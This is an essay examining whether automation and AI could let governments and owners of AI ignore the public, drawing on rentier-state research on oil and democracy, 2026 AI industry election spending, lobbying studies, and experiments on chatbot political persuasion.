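An army that can disperse any crowd still has to control the country afterward, and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that robots will make this easier. It forecasts that governments will become able to produce weapons without popular support, find and destroy dissenters cheaply, and ignore mass protests, although individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. It compares autonomous weapons to the old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled, so that sympathy wouldn't restrain them.

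One commenter objects that governing a conquered country is now harder than winning the war, because a modern economy yields very little to a government whose people don't accept it. Even if robots fight better than riflemen, they are no better at persuading people to cooperate. The commenter thinks the same is true at home, because a large enough protest forces a government to occupy its own cities. The commenter estimates, without giving a source, that governments lose such struggles between 5% and 20% of the time, which is enough risk to make concessions attractive.

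The reply is that automation removes the need for cooperation. A government that relied on mines, power stations and robot factories would have to secure those places but wouldn't need the goodwill of the people living around them. The first commenter answers that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the government was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. A third participant points out that the two sides largely agree on how this would work and disagree only about whether rulers would be willing to do that.

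The claim about numbers is too strong, because the answer depends on cost. Suppose a mine produces output worth V a year, sabotage destroys a share d of it, and guarding it costs G. It is worth holding if

V(1 − d) > G.

Suppose an occupier holds a mine that produces 100 units a year. If saboteurs destroy half the output and human guards cost 60 units, the occupier loses 10 units a year and would do better to leave or make a deal. If robot guards cost only 20, the occupier gains 30 a year, and it is worth staying until sabotage destroys more than 80% of the output. Cheap drones would help the saboteurs too, so the share they destroy might rise as the cost of guarding fell. A remote mine would probably be easy to hold. A city, or a data centre that depended on hundreds of kilometres of power lines, would be harder.

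Another participant argues that governments may not need to occupy territory. On this view, Russia would be satisfied if Ukraine could no longer raise a serious army, and Israel if Iran could no longer defend its airspace, whoever governed those countries. The first commenter replies that bombing can weaken a state but can't install a new government, and that Russia's early advance on Kyiv makes sense only as an attempt to install one. Even if bombing is enough in foreign wars, an elite facing a revolt at home has to hold at least the places where it lives and keeps its machines, so it can't bomb the country and leave.

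Peace Science Digest reports that between 1955 and 2013, rulers resorted to mass killing in 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones. Some of the governments that stopped short of mass killing when they faced peaceful revolts may have done so only because they doubted that their soldiers would obey, or because they needed the people in the crowd to go back to work. Automation would remove both reasons. Moral scruples would remain, and fear of other countries might too, though Stephan and Chenoweth found that international sanctions had no effect on whether campaigns against repressive governments succeeded.

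Rulers may also have an option between consent and mass killing. The first commenter says that knowing who opposes you doesn't make it profitable to kill them. That is a good argument when the opponents are numerous and the economy needs their work, but it is much weaker if surveillance can identify the few thousand people capable of organising everyone else. A government could imprison those few and pay the rest a modest income. It would then need most people only to prefer the income to the risk of arrest.

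## Do states answer to people whose work they do not need?

Rentier states hardly need their people's work because they get most of their income from a resource such as oil, not from taxing that work. This makes them the nearest existing test of how a government might behave in an AI-transformed economy. Some have given their people good schools and hospitals, while others have left them in poverty.

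### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these states to predict what AI will do. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. States that tax wages therefore build schools, roads and reliable courts, and companies that compete for scarce workers pay them well. If AI can do the work more cheaply, Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to stop making these investments because they will no longer bring a return.

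They don't think a lasting preference for human workers would change this. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children, but somebody has to pay her. A government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay fees.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers made up a similar share of revenue elsewhere, they would take that as a sign that the curse had begun.

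Drago and Laine accept that institutions and culture can resist such incentives, but they expect the incentives to outweigh them in the long run. One of their examples resembles Smith's account of the gun. Bronze weapons were scarce, which let a small elite of charioteers dominate everyone else until iron made it possible to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. Such a change can take a long time, though, as the end of feudalism did.

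People who lose their jobs keep their votes, so in a democracy the argument must also show that voting would stop working. Drago and Laine accept that it might keep working, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

### How oil income can weaken the public

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, assembled the standard explanation from studies of individual countries. A government with oil income can tax its people lightly or not at all. In early modern England and France, people demanded representation when their kings wanted more tax, so people who pay little may have less reason to ask for a say. The government can also spend oil money on jobs, subsidies and favours, which give people something to lose by opposing it. It can use the money to keep business groups and civic associations dependent on the state, and to pay for more soldiers and police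 if people demand democracy anyway.

Oil may also weaken the public without any deliberate policy. An economy that grows by exporting oil doesn't need many educated workers with specialised skills, and such workers have often had the confidence and bargaining power to press for democracy.

Ross found some, though uneven, support for each of the government's methods. When the share of revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits was ten percentage points higher, a country scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of democracy the following year. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, which suggests low taxes explain part of it. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

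The measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would appear to tax heavily even if its citizens paid nothing, so we can't infer from the finding whether those citizens would still demand a say.

The evidence on repression is weaker still. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have a larger share of their workers in the military. Accounting for military spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 6%.

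A comparison with farming supports the general idea better. Countries that exported a lot of food or other crops were no less democratic than similar countries that didn't. Farming employs many people and brings the state less money, so a government that depends on it can't ignore the population as easily.

### Whether oil hinders democracy at all

Ross's main estimates cover 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and adjust for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on the ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. The loss was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

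But oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Some of those differences, such as a history of absolute monarchy, could explain both weak democracy and dependence on oil, since a country that has failed to develop other industries will depend more on its oil. Ross noted that when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

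Haber and Menaldo studied this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data on 163 countries going back to 1800, adjusting for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected the whole world. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with a rise of about 0.06 points a year on a 100-point democracy scale. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.

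Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries can't be used to test the theory, because many governments couldn't live on oil revenue until the 1970s. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept a large part of the profits until governments renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

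Between 1940 and 1980, a dictatorship had about a 1.7% chance each year of becoming a democracy, with or without oil. Between 1981 and 2002, the chance was 3.7% a year for countries without significant oil income and 1.6% for those with it. Over all 22 years, those later rates would give a dictatorship a 56% chance of becoming a democracy without oil and a 29% chance with it.

Andersen and Ross also followed each country over time, as Haber and Menaldo had. When they allowed oil's effect to change in 1982 or a later year, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 0.2 to 0.3 points a year after the change. They think Haber and Menaldo's examination of individual countries failed because it lacked a comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more.

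This is a good reply because it explains why the effect appeared when it did. But the later period covers only about 25 years and a single worldwide wave of democratisation, and Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that government control of oil income caused the change. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent instead found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil liberties. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

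Even if Andersen and Ross are right, oil has a modest influence: they estimate that it accounts for about 4.5% of the changes over time in the level of democracy in oil-rich dictatorships. They also cite several studies in which oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. This evidence supports the fear that AI income would help existing dictators keep power, but gives much less reason to expect that such income would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

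### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that used its oil well. It has saved much of the income in a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had capable officials, working courts and an attentive press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

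But Norway has always needed workers. If oil provides 30% of state revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people who work. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they would last if the state no longer needed anybody's taxes.

Institutions also do little to explain why some dictatorships share their oil money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman, a Gulf monarchy, with Equatorial Guinea in central Africa. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money. The comparison somewhat overstates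 Oman's relative success, because Equatorial Guinea didn't become a large oil producer until the 1990s.

In 1968, when Oman was already earning money from oil, Sultan Said budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then left-wing insurgents in the south aimed to take over the whole country. In 1970, after a related group attacked the army in the north, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and his British advisers believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973, but defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975.

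Eibl and Hertog tested this explanation in other countries. When an oil-rich government faced an organised movement that wanted to replace it, secondary-school enrolment over the following 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than otherwise expected. They found no consistent improvement where the country had little oil or the rebels wanted to secede. The estimate for schools rests on only nine oil-rich countries, and the results held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones. Still, the results fit what happened in Oman, where the ruler used oil money to be generous because he feared losing power.

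This supports the pessimists' view that governments share when they are afraid. Drago and Laine accept that revolt has worked this way but, like other pessimists, doubt that it will work against AI surveillance and drones. They also raise the commitment problem, which is that a ruler who has bought off his people could later return to repression.

Oman's record on this last point is more encouraging. Its government had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet child mortality kept falling for more than three decades. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. That protection would weaken if opponents could no longer organise. Omanis received schools and clinics but not the power to choose their government, so this was still elite capture. Eibl and Hertog think rulers prefer this arrangement because it costs them little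 of their oil income and leaves them in charge.

The Gulf states also show that governments don't simply reward the people whose work they need. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but citizens receive the generous benefits. The government can send foreign workers home, while its citizens remain. Oil money can also fund these benefits because there are few citizens. A large country might find the same benefits much harder to afford, unless automation made it correspondingly richer.

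### Where AI differs from oil

AI resembles oil in that it needs a lot of capital, a few organisations control it, and it may bring in large revenues with few workers. In some respects it could leave the public weaker than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, but AI could replace the soldiers and officials. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, and demand for it may fall, so rulers of oil states have some reason to prepare for an economy that depends on people again. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which has tried to develop other industries and reform its treatment of women at the same time.

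Other differences favour the public, at least at first. An oilfield stays where it is and can keep producing after a government seizes it. An AI company depends on skilled staff who can resign, chips that often come from abroad, and a large supply of electricity. If a government seized the company, the company might soon fall behind its rivals. But this dependence gives leverage mainly to the staff and suppliers, and the staff could lose theirs as AI takes over more of their research.

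Oil states also don't need their own people as customers, because they sell to foreigners, most of whom live on wages earned in other industries. If AI ended wages everywhere, there would be no foreign wage earners to sell to. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich individuals could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves. Until they can, AI companies need customers with money. The industry as a whole therefore has a reason to want people to have incomes, but a single company gains little from paying wages that people will mostly spend elsewhere. Somebody would have to make all the companies contribute, which brings back the question of whether voters can tax them.

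AI may not earn oil-sized profits either. Oil is profitable because it is scarce and some countries can produce it very cheaply. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition should push the price down towards the cost of running it, and much of the benefit would go to users. The large profits would then go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land, power stations or advanced chips.

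The most important difference between oil and AI may be who receives the income. According to Andersen and Ross, oil began to protect dictators once governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI profits currently go to private companies, so governments are in roughly the position of oil-producing states before the 1970s, when much of the money from a valuable industry on their territory went to others. Such a government still needs its taxpayers, but the companies' owners don't, and they have a strong reason to spend part of their profits on keeping any government from taking the rest.

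## Can money decide elections and laws?

Owners who want to protect their profits from the state can spend money on politics in four ways. They can advertise to voters, fund some candidates and attack others before most people are paying attention, lobby officials over the wording of laws, and control the media and AI systems that people use to follow politics. Advertising in a general election is the most visible of these and probably the least effective, so owners may have a lot of influence even when the candidates they back lose.

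### Whether the rich already get their way

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that US policy follows the wishes of the rich. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. The government made about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. Interest groups had considerable influence too. Once Gilens and Page accounted for interest groups and the views of affluent people, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

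J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and reached a milder conclusion. Majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured influence differently. Branham and colleagues looked at which group's majority got its way, whereas Gilens and Page looked at whether a change became more likely as a group's support for it rose. Middle-income and affluent people's views tend to rise and fall together, so Gilens and Page had to estimate each group's influence from fairly small differences between them. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that this method could badly underestimate middle-income people's influence. Gilens and Page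 replied that middle-income people may get what they want mostly because the affluent happen to want it too.

That coincidence might end under full automation. "Affluent" here means people around the 90th percentile of income, many of them managers, doctors and engineers who live on their pay. If machines took their jobs, their interests would be much closer to a shop assistant's than to a data centre owner's. Ordinary surveys include too few very rich people to show what they want, so neither side in this dispute has measured the influence of the group that matters most in an AI-transformed economy.

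### Why advertising changes few votes in general elections

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign writes to, phones or visits a random selection of voters, and researchers later compare their choices with those of voters the campaign didn't contact. The best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. In the last two months before the election, campaigns changed the vote of roughly one in 800 people they contacted, so a campaign that reached 400,000 people would gain about 500 votes.

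Close to a general election, most voters can rely on party labels and have already heard plenty of arguments from both sides. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels are less help. Campaigns also persuaded some people months before a general election, but the effect faded before they voted.

These experiments include little evidence about television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) that TV advertising does win votes, with much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential elections. The experiments also measure what extra campaigning adds to a race that already has plenty of it, so they don't show that a candidate with no money could win.

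### Choosing who gets on the ballot

Money should therefore matter most where voters know least about the candidates, and California's 2026 legislative elections fit that prediction. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) describes a state Assembly race in which Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement. Her side's polling put her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. In the eight weeks before the June primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

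The groups spent fifteen times as much as Pulido's own campaign, or nearly $19 for each of the district's roughly half a million residents. Pulido later won the seat. Briceño blames the money for her defeat. She isn't a neutral judge, and internal polls often overstate a candidate's support, but her account is plausible. Both candidates were Democrats, so the party label could not help voters choose between them.

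Pulido was one of at least nine business-backed Democrats who won seats after Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million on legislative races. One new group, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million, and another, funded mainly by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Wolffe reports that almost all the candidates favoured by the new tech-backed groups won, although voters broadly distrusted both AI and billionaires. The winners will vote on AI and data centres, the issues that Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, say were at stake for the companies.

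The cryptocurrency industry's record in federal elections also suggests that money has more influence in primaries than in general elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and about 64% of it backed winners. Fairshake, the industry's main network of super PACs, then lost three of its four competitive races in November. But some of the industry's expensive primary campaigns also failed. It spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, and she won by nearly eight points.

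A donor who succeeds at this stage doesn't need to persuade voters in the general election. If both remaining candidates oppose a tax on AI companies, voters can choose freely between them and still not get the tax.

### The AI industry's first big election

The AI industry entered the 2026 congressional elections divided. Leading the Future, its largest network of super PACs, supports light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

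Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three political committees, wants stronger AI safeguards. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either donation to influence an election. This restriction probably limits the group's election spending less than it seems to, because a group with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

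Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own but took back $25 million before the election, Anastasakos (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing the New York Times.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, about $50 million of it to help Democrats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Most of the money went to primaries. By late October, only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections, by Sledge's count.

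The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. He ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

It is hard to say which network won. Leading the Future defeated a politician it had singled out as a warning to others, and it spent about half as much as the opposing network. But Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose lighter regulation. Outside spending in the race came to more than $40 million, including at least $17 million from other groups, whose money may have mattered more than either network's.

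The table shows some of the networks' other races, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, including an allied committee's spending | – | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
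| Florida, 25th district | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz | $0.9 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $1.0 million for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Democrats had a good year, and of the six Republicans the networks backed in these races, only Ricketts won. Of the five who lost, Anthropic's allies backed Singer and Marques, and OpenAI's president and his allies backed Graham, Flint and Buckhout. In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham, because her opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

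Some donors concluded that their money was not working. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, telling staff it was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026), but it finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

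### What the results can and cannot show

Donors often support candidates who would have won anyway, so their success rates are very weak evidence that their money decides elections. Fairshake said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that they had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If the money had made no difference and each candidate had had an even chance in those 18 races, the probability of winning at least ten would have been about 41%.

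Defeats are hard to interpret too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, but about $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on a single Ohio Senate seat. Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost without the spending, perhaps by more. Graham lost by 4.4 points, and nobody could tell from that result whether the advertising had gained her one point.

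A better test compares similar races in which spending differed. The economist Steven Levitt did this in 1994 by studying pairs of congressional candidates who faced each other more than once, so the candidates' appeal stayed roughly constant. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. This agrees with the later experiments, although Levitt studied spending by candidates' own campaigns, before super PACs existed.

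Donors can use money to influence politicians as well as to win elections. White argues that small gifts to safe candidates buy or reward loyalty. Large funds can also frighten politicians who are never targeted. Suppose a super PAC spends $10 million to defeat one critic, and 20 other legislators then drop a bill the industry dislikes. The election returns would show one defeat, but most of the donors' benefit would come from the other 20 legislators. The 2026 results should make this threat less frightening, at least in general elections, though legislators in California have less reason to feel safe.

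Very rich individuals fared no better than the industries in the most prominent races. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Yet a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing in the count the next day. That vote tested more directly than any congressional race whether voters will tax capital, and Kalla and Broockman's research suggests that money can persuade people in such votes. But voters may also have worried that billionaires would leave the state, so the early count doesn't show that money decided the result.

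### What lobbying can buy

Lobbyists have to influence far fewer people than advertisers do, and the public rarely sees the details lobbyists care about. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donations help people reach politicians. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and their representative. All the attendees had donated to campaigns, but the group revealed this only to some randomly chosen offices. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others did.

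Lobbying doesn't guarantee a favourable law, but such a law can be worth far more than the cost of lobbying for it. In 2004, Congress gave US companies a tax break on foreign profits they brought home. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure probably overstates what lobbying achieved, since Congress might have passed the tax break anyway. But it shows why owners facing a tax on AI profits would be willing to spend heavily to influence the law.

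The side with more money doesn't reliably win, however. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and its success. Existing policy usually survived, no matter who wanted to change it. That pattern would favor owners over people who expect to lose their wages. The existing tax system relies heavily on taxing work, so voters would need to change it, while owners would only need to block the change.

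An industry that fails to stop a law can also weaken its details. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a company's first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI companies and investors lobbied against it. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it under an agreement that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, a change few voters would have noticed.

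### Public opinion and the bills in Congress

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Anthropic (2026) cited a poll in its announcement of its February donation in which 69% said the government was doing too little. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan.

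By December, Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate the most advanced AI. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

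- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a defeat for Leading the Future. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its sponsors, it was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois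 already have. A federal law that overrode them would have undone the regulators' main successes so far.

Voters may still get very little. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next one, but President Trump can veto its bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The US system makes it hard to pass almost anything, so the delay isn't clear evidence that the industry has bought Congress.

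All three proposals are also about safety, where voters have wealthy allies because Anthropic and many AI researchers want regulation too. A bill to tax AI profits and share out the money might have no such allies, and Congress has not yet tested the industry with one.

### A country that limits spending

Britain restricts campaign spending much more tightly than the United States. At the 2024 general election, a party that contested every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million, or roughly $43 million, in the year before the vote. The US crypto industry spent one and a half times that amount on one Senate seat in Ohio. British law also limits spending by each candidate and by outside groups, and it bans paid political advertising on television and radio.

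*How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies 2021) compares British constituencies where reforms changed the spending limits with those where they did not, using records of more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019. Where the law allowed more spending, campaigns cost more, fewer candidates stood, elections were less competitive and incumbents had a larger advantage. Spending limits therefore seem to widen voters' choice of candidates, and the stage when that choice is set is also where money appears to be most effective in American elections.

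But rich people can still gain influence when campaign spending is limited. Britain did not cap donations in 2024, and in 2025 the investor Christopher Harborne gave £9 million to the party Reform UK. Rich people can also pay for think tanks or buy newspapers. Cheap campaigns don't guarantee equal treatment either. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found in *Not Just Money* (2021) that German policy, like American policy, followed the views of the rich much more closely than those of the poor, although German campaigns depend far less on private money. Politicians who are well off and mostly meet other well-off people may favour them without any payment.

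The United States could not easily copy the British rules. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that limits on independent campaign spending violate free speech, so Congress would need a constitutional amendment or for the court to change its position.

### What an elite might do with cheap persuasion

Research on past campaigns may be a poor guide if AI turns out to be much more persuasive than leaflets. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what an elite would do if persuasion became cheap. The elite prefers one of two policies and needs the support of at least half the public to get it. Getting that policy is worth H to the elite. It can change the share of people who support a policy by x, at a cost c(x) that rises faster as x grows, because each additional person is harder to win over.

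If the elite has only the present to think about, it does nothing when it already has a majority. Otherwise it moves opinion just to the halfway mark, provided the distance is no more than Δ, where

c(Δ) = H.

For example, suppose the cost is kx² and H is 1, so that Δ is 1/√k. If k is 100, the elite will shift opinion by at most 10 percentage points, which is too little to win a majority for a policy with 35% support. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter of its original level, the elite will shift opinion by up to 20 points, and the same policy becomes worth pursuing. If AI cuts the cost to one twenty-fifth of its original level, the elite can afford to overcome any majority.

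An elite that plans ahead has a reason to keep the public divided, because it may want a different policy later and a nearly even split is cheap to tip either way. Suppose 60% of people support the policy the elite wants now, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next time. If the two periods matter equally, its cheapest plan in this example is to *reduce* support for its own policy to about 57%. This costs something now, but it cuts the elite's expected total spending on persuasion by a third. Kunievsky calls this tendency to divide the public a "polarization pull".

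The result is less clear when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. Each then has some reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn, because a rival can easily win back an evenly divided public. This competition can make people agree more, but they still may not get what they would have wanted without the persuasion.

Owners of AI might not behave like the single elite in Kunievsky's model, because their preferences on tax are unlikely to change. An elite that always wants low taxes doesn't need a public whose opinion it can shift either way. In the model, it only has to keep opposition to higher taxes at about half. Kunievsky also leaves the elite's motives open, so the elite could be seeking support for a policy that benefits everyone. More importantly, he assumes that enough spending will change anyone's mind, and whether AI can do that is a question for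 experiments.

### How persuasive AI is

The largest experiments tested conversations with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 AI models on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The most effective approach was to give people a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

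These results do not clearly favour the rich. With the special training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. An elite's opponents could therefore have the same tools, just as both sides now have television advertisements.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The 3.9-point shift is several times the usual effect of a video advertisement, but it measures how people rated the candidates, and a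 change of that size may not change how someone votes.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to get voters to do so, and many of the people it most wants to persuade will refuse. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They found that, among people who saw them, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with about $100 by conventional methods, but that reaching large numbers of people by chatbot would be much harder.

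In Kunievsky's terms, this cuts the cost by a quarter to a half, far less than the twenty-fivefold fall that would let an elite overcome any majority. But the experiments used models that are now outdated, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. Getting people's attention will probably stay difficult for longer.

### Owning the systems people already use

A company that runs a popular AI assistant doesn't face that difficulty, because people already come to it with their questions. Controlling a news source can give a similar advantage. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where local cable systems added Fox News than in towns where they didn't. That effect is small, but 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 election.

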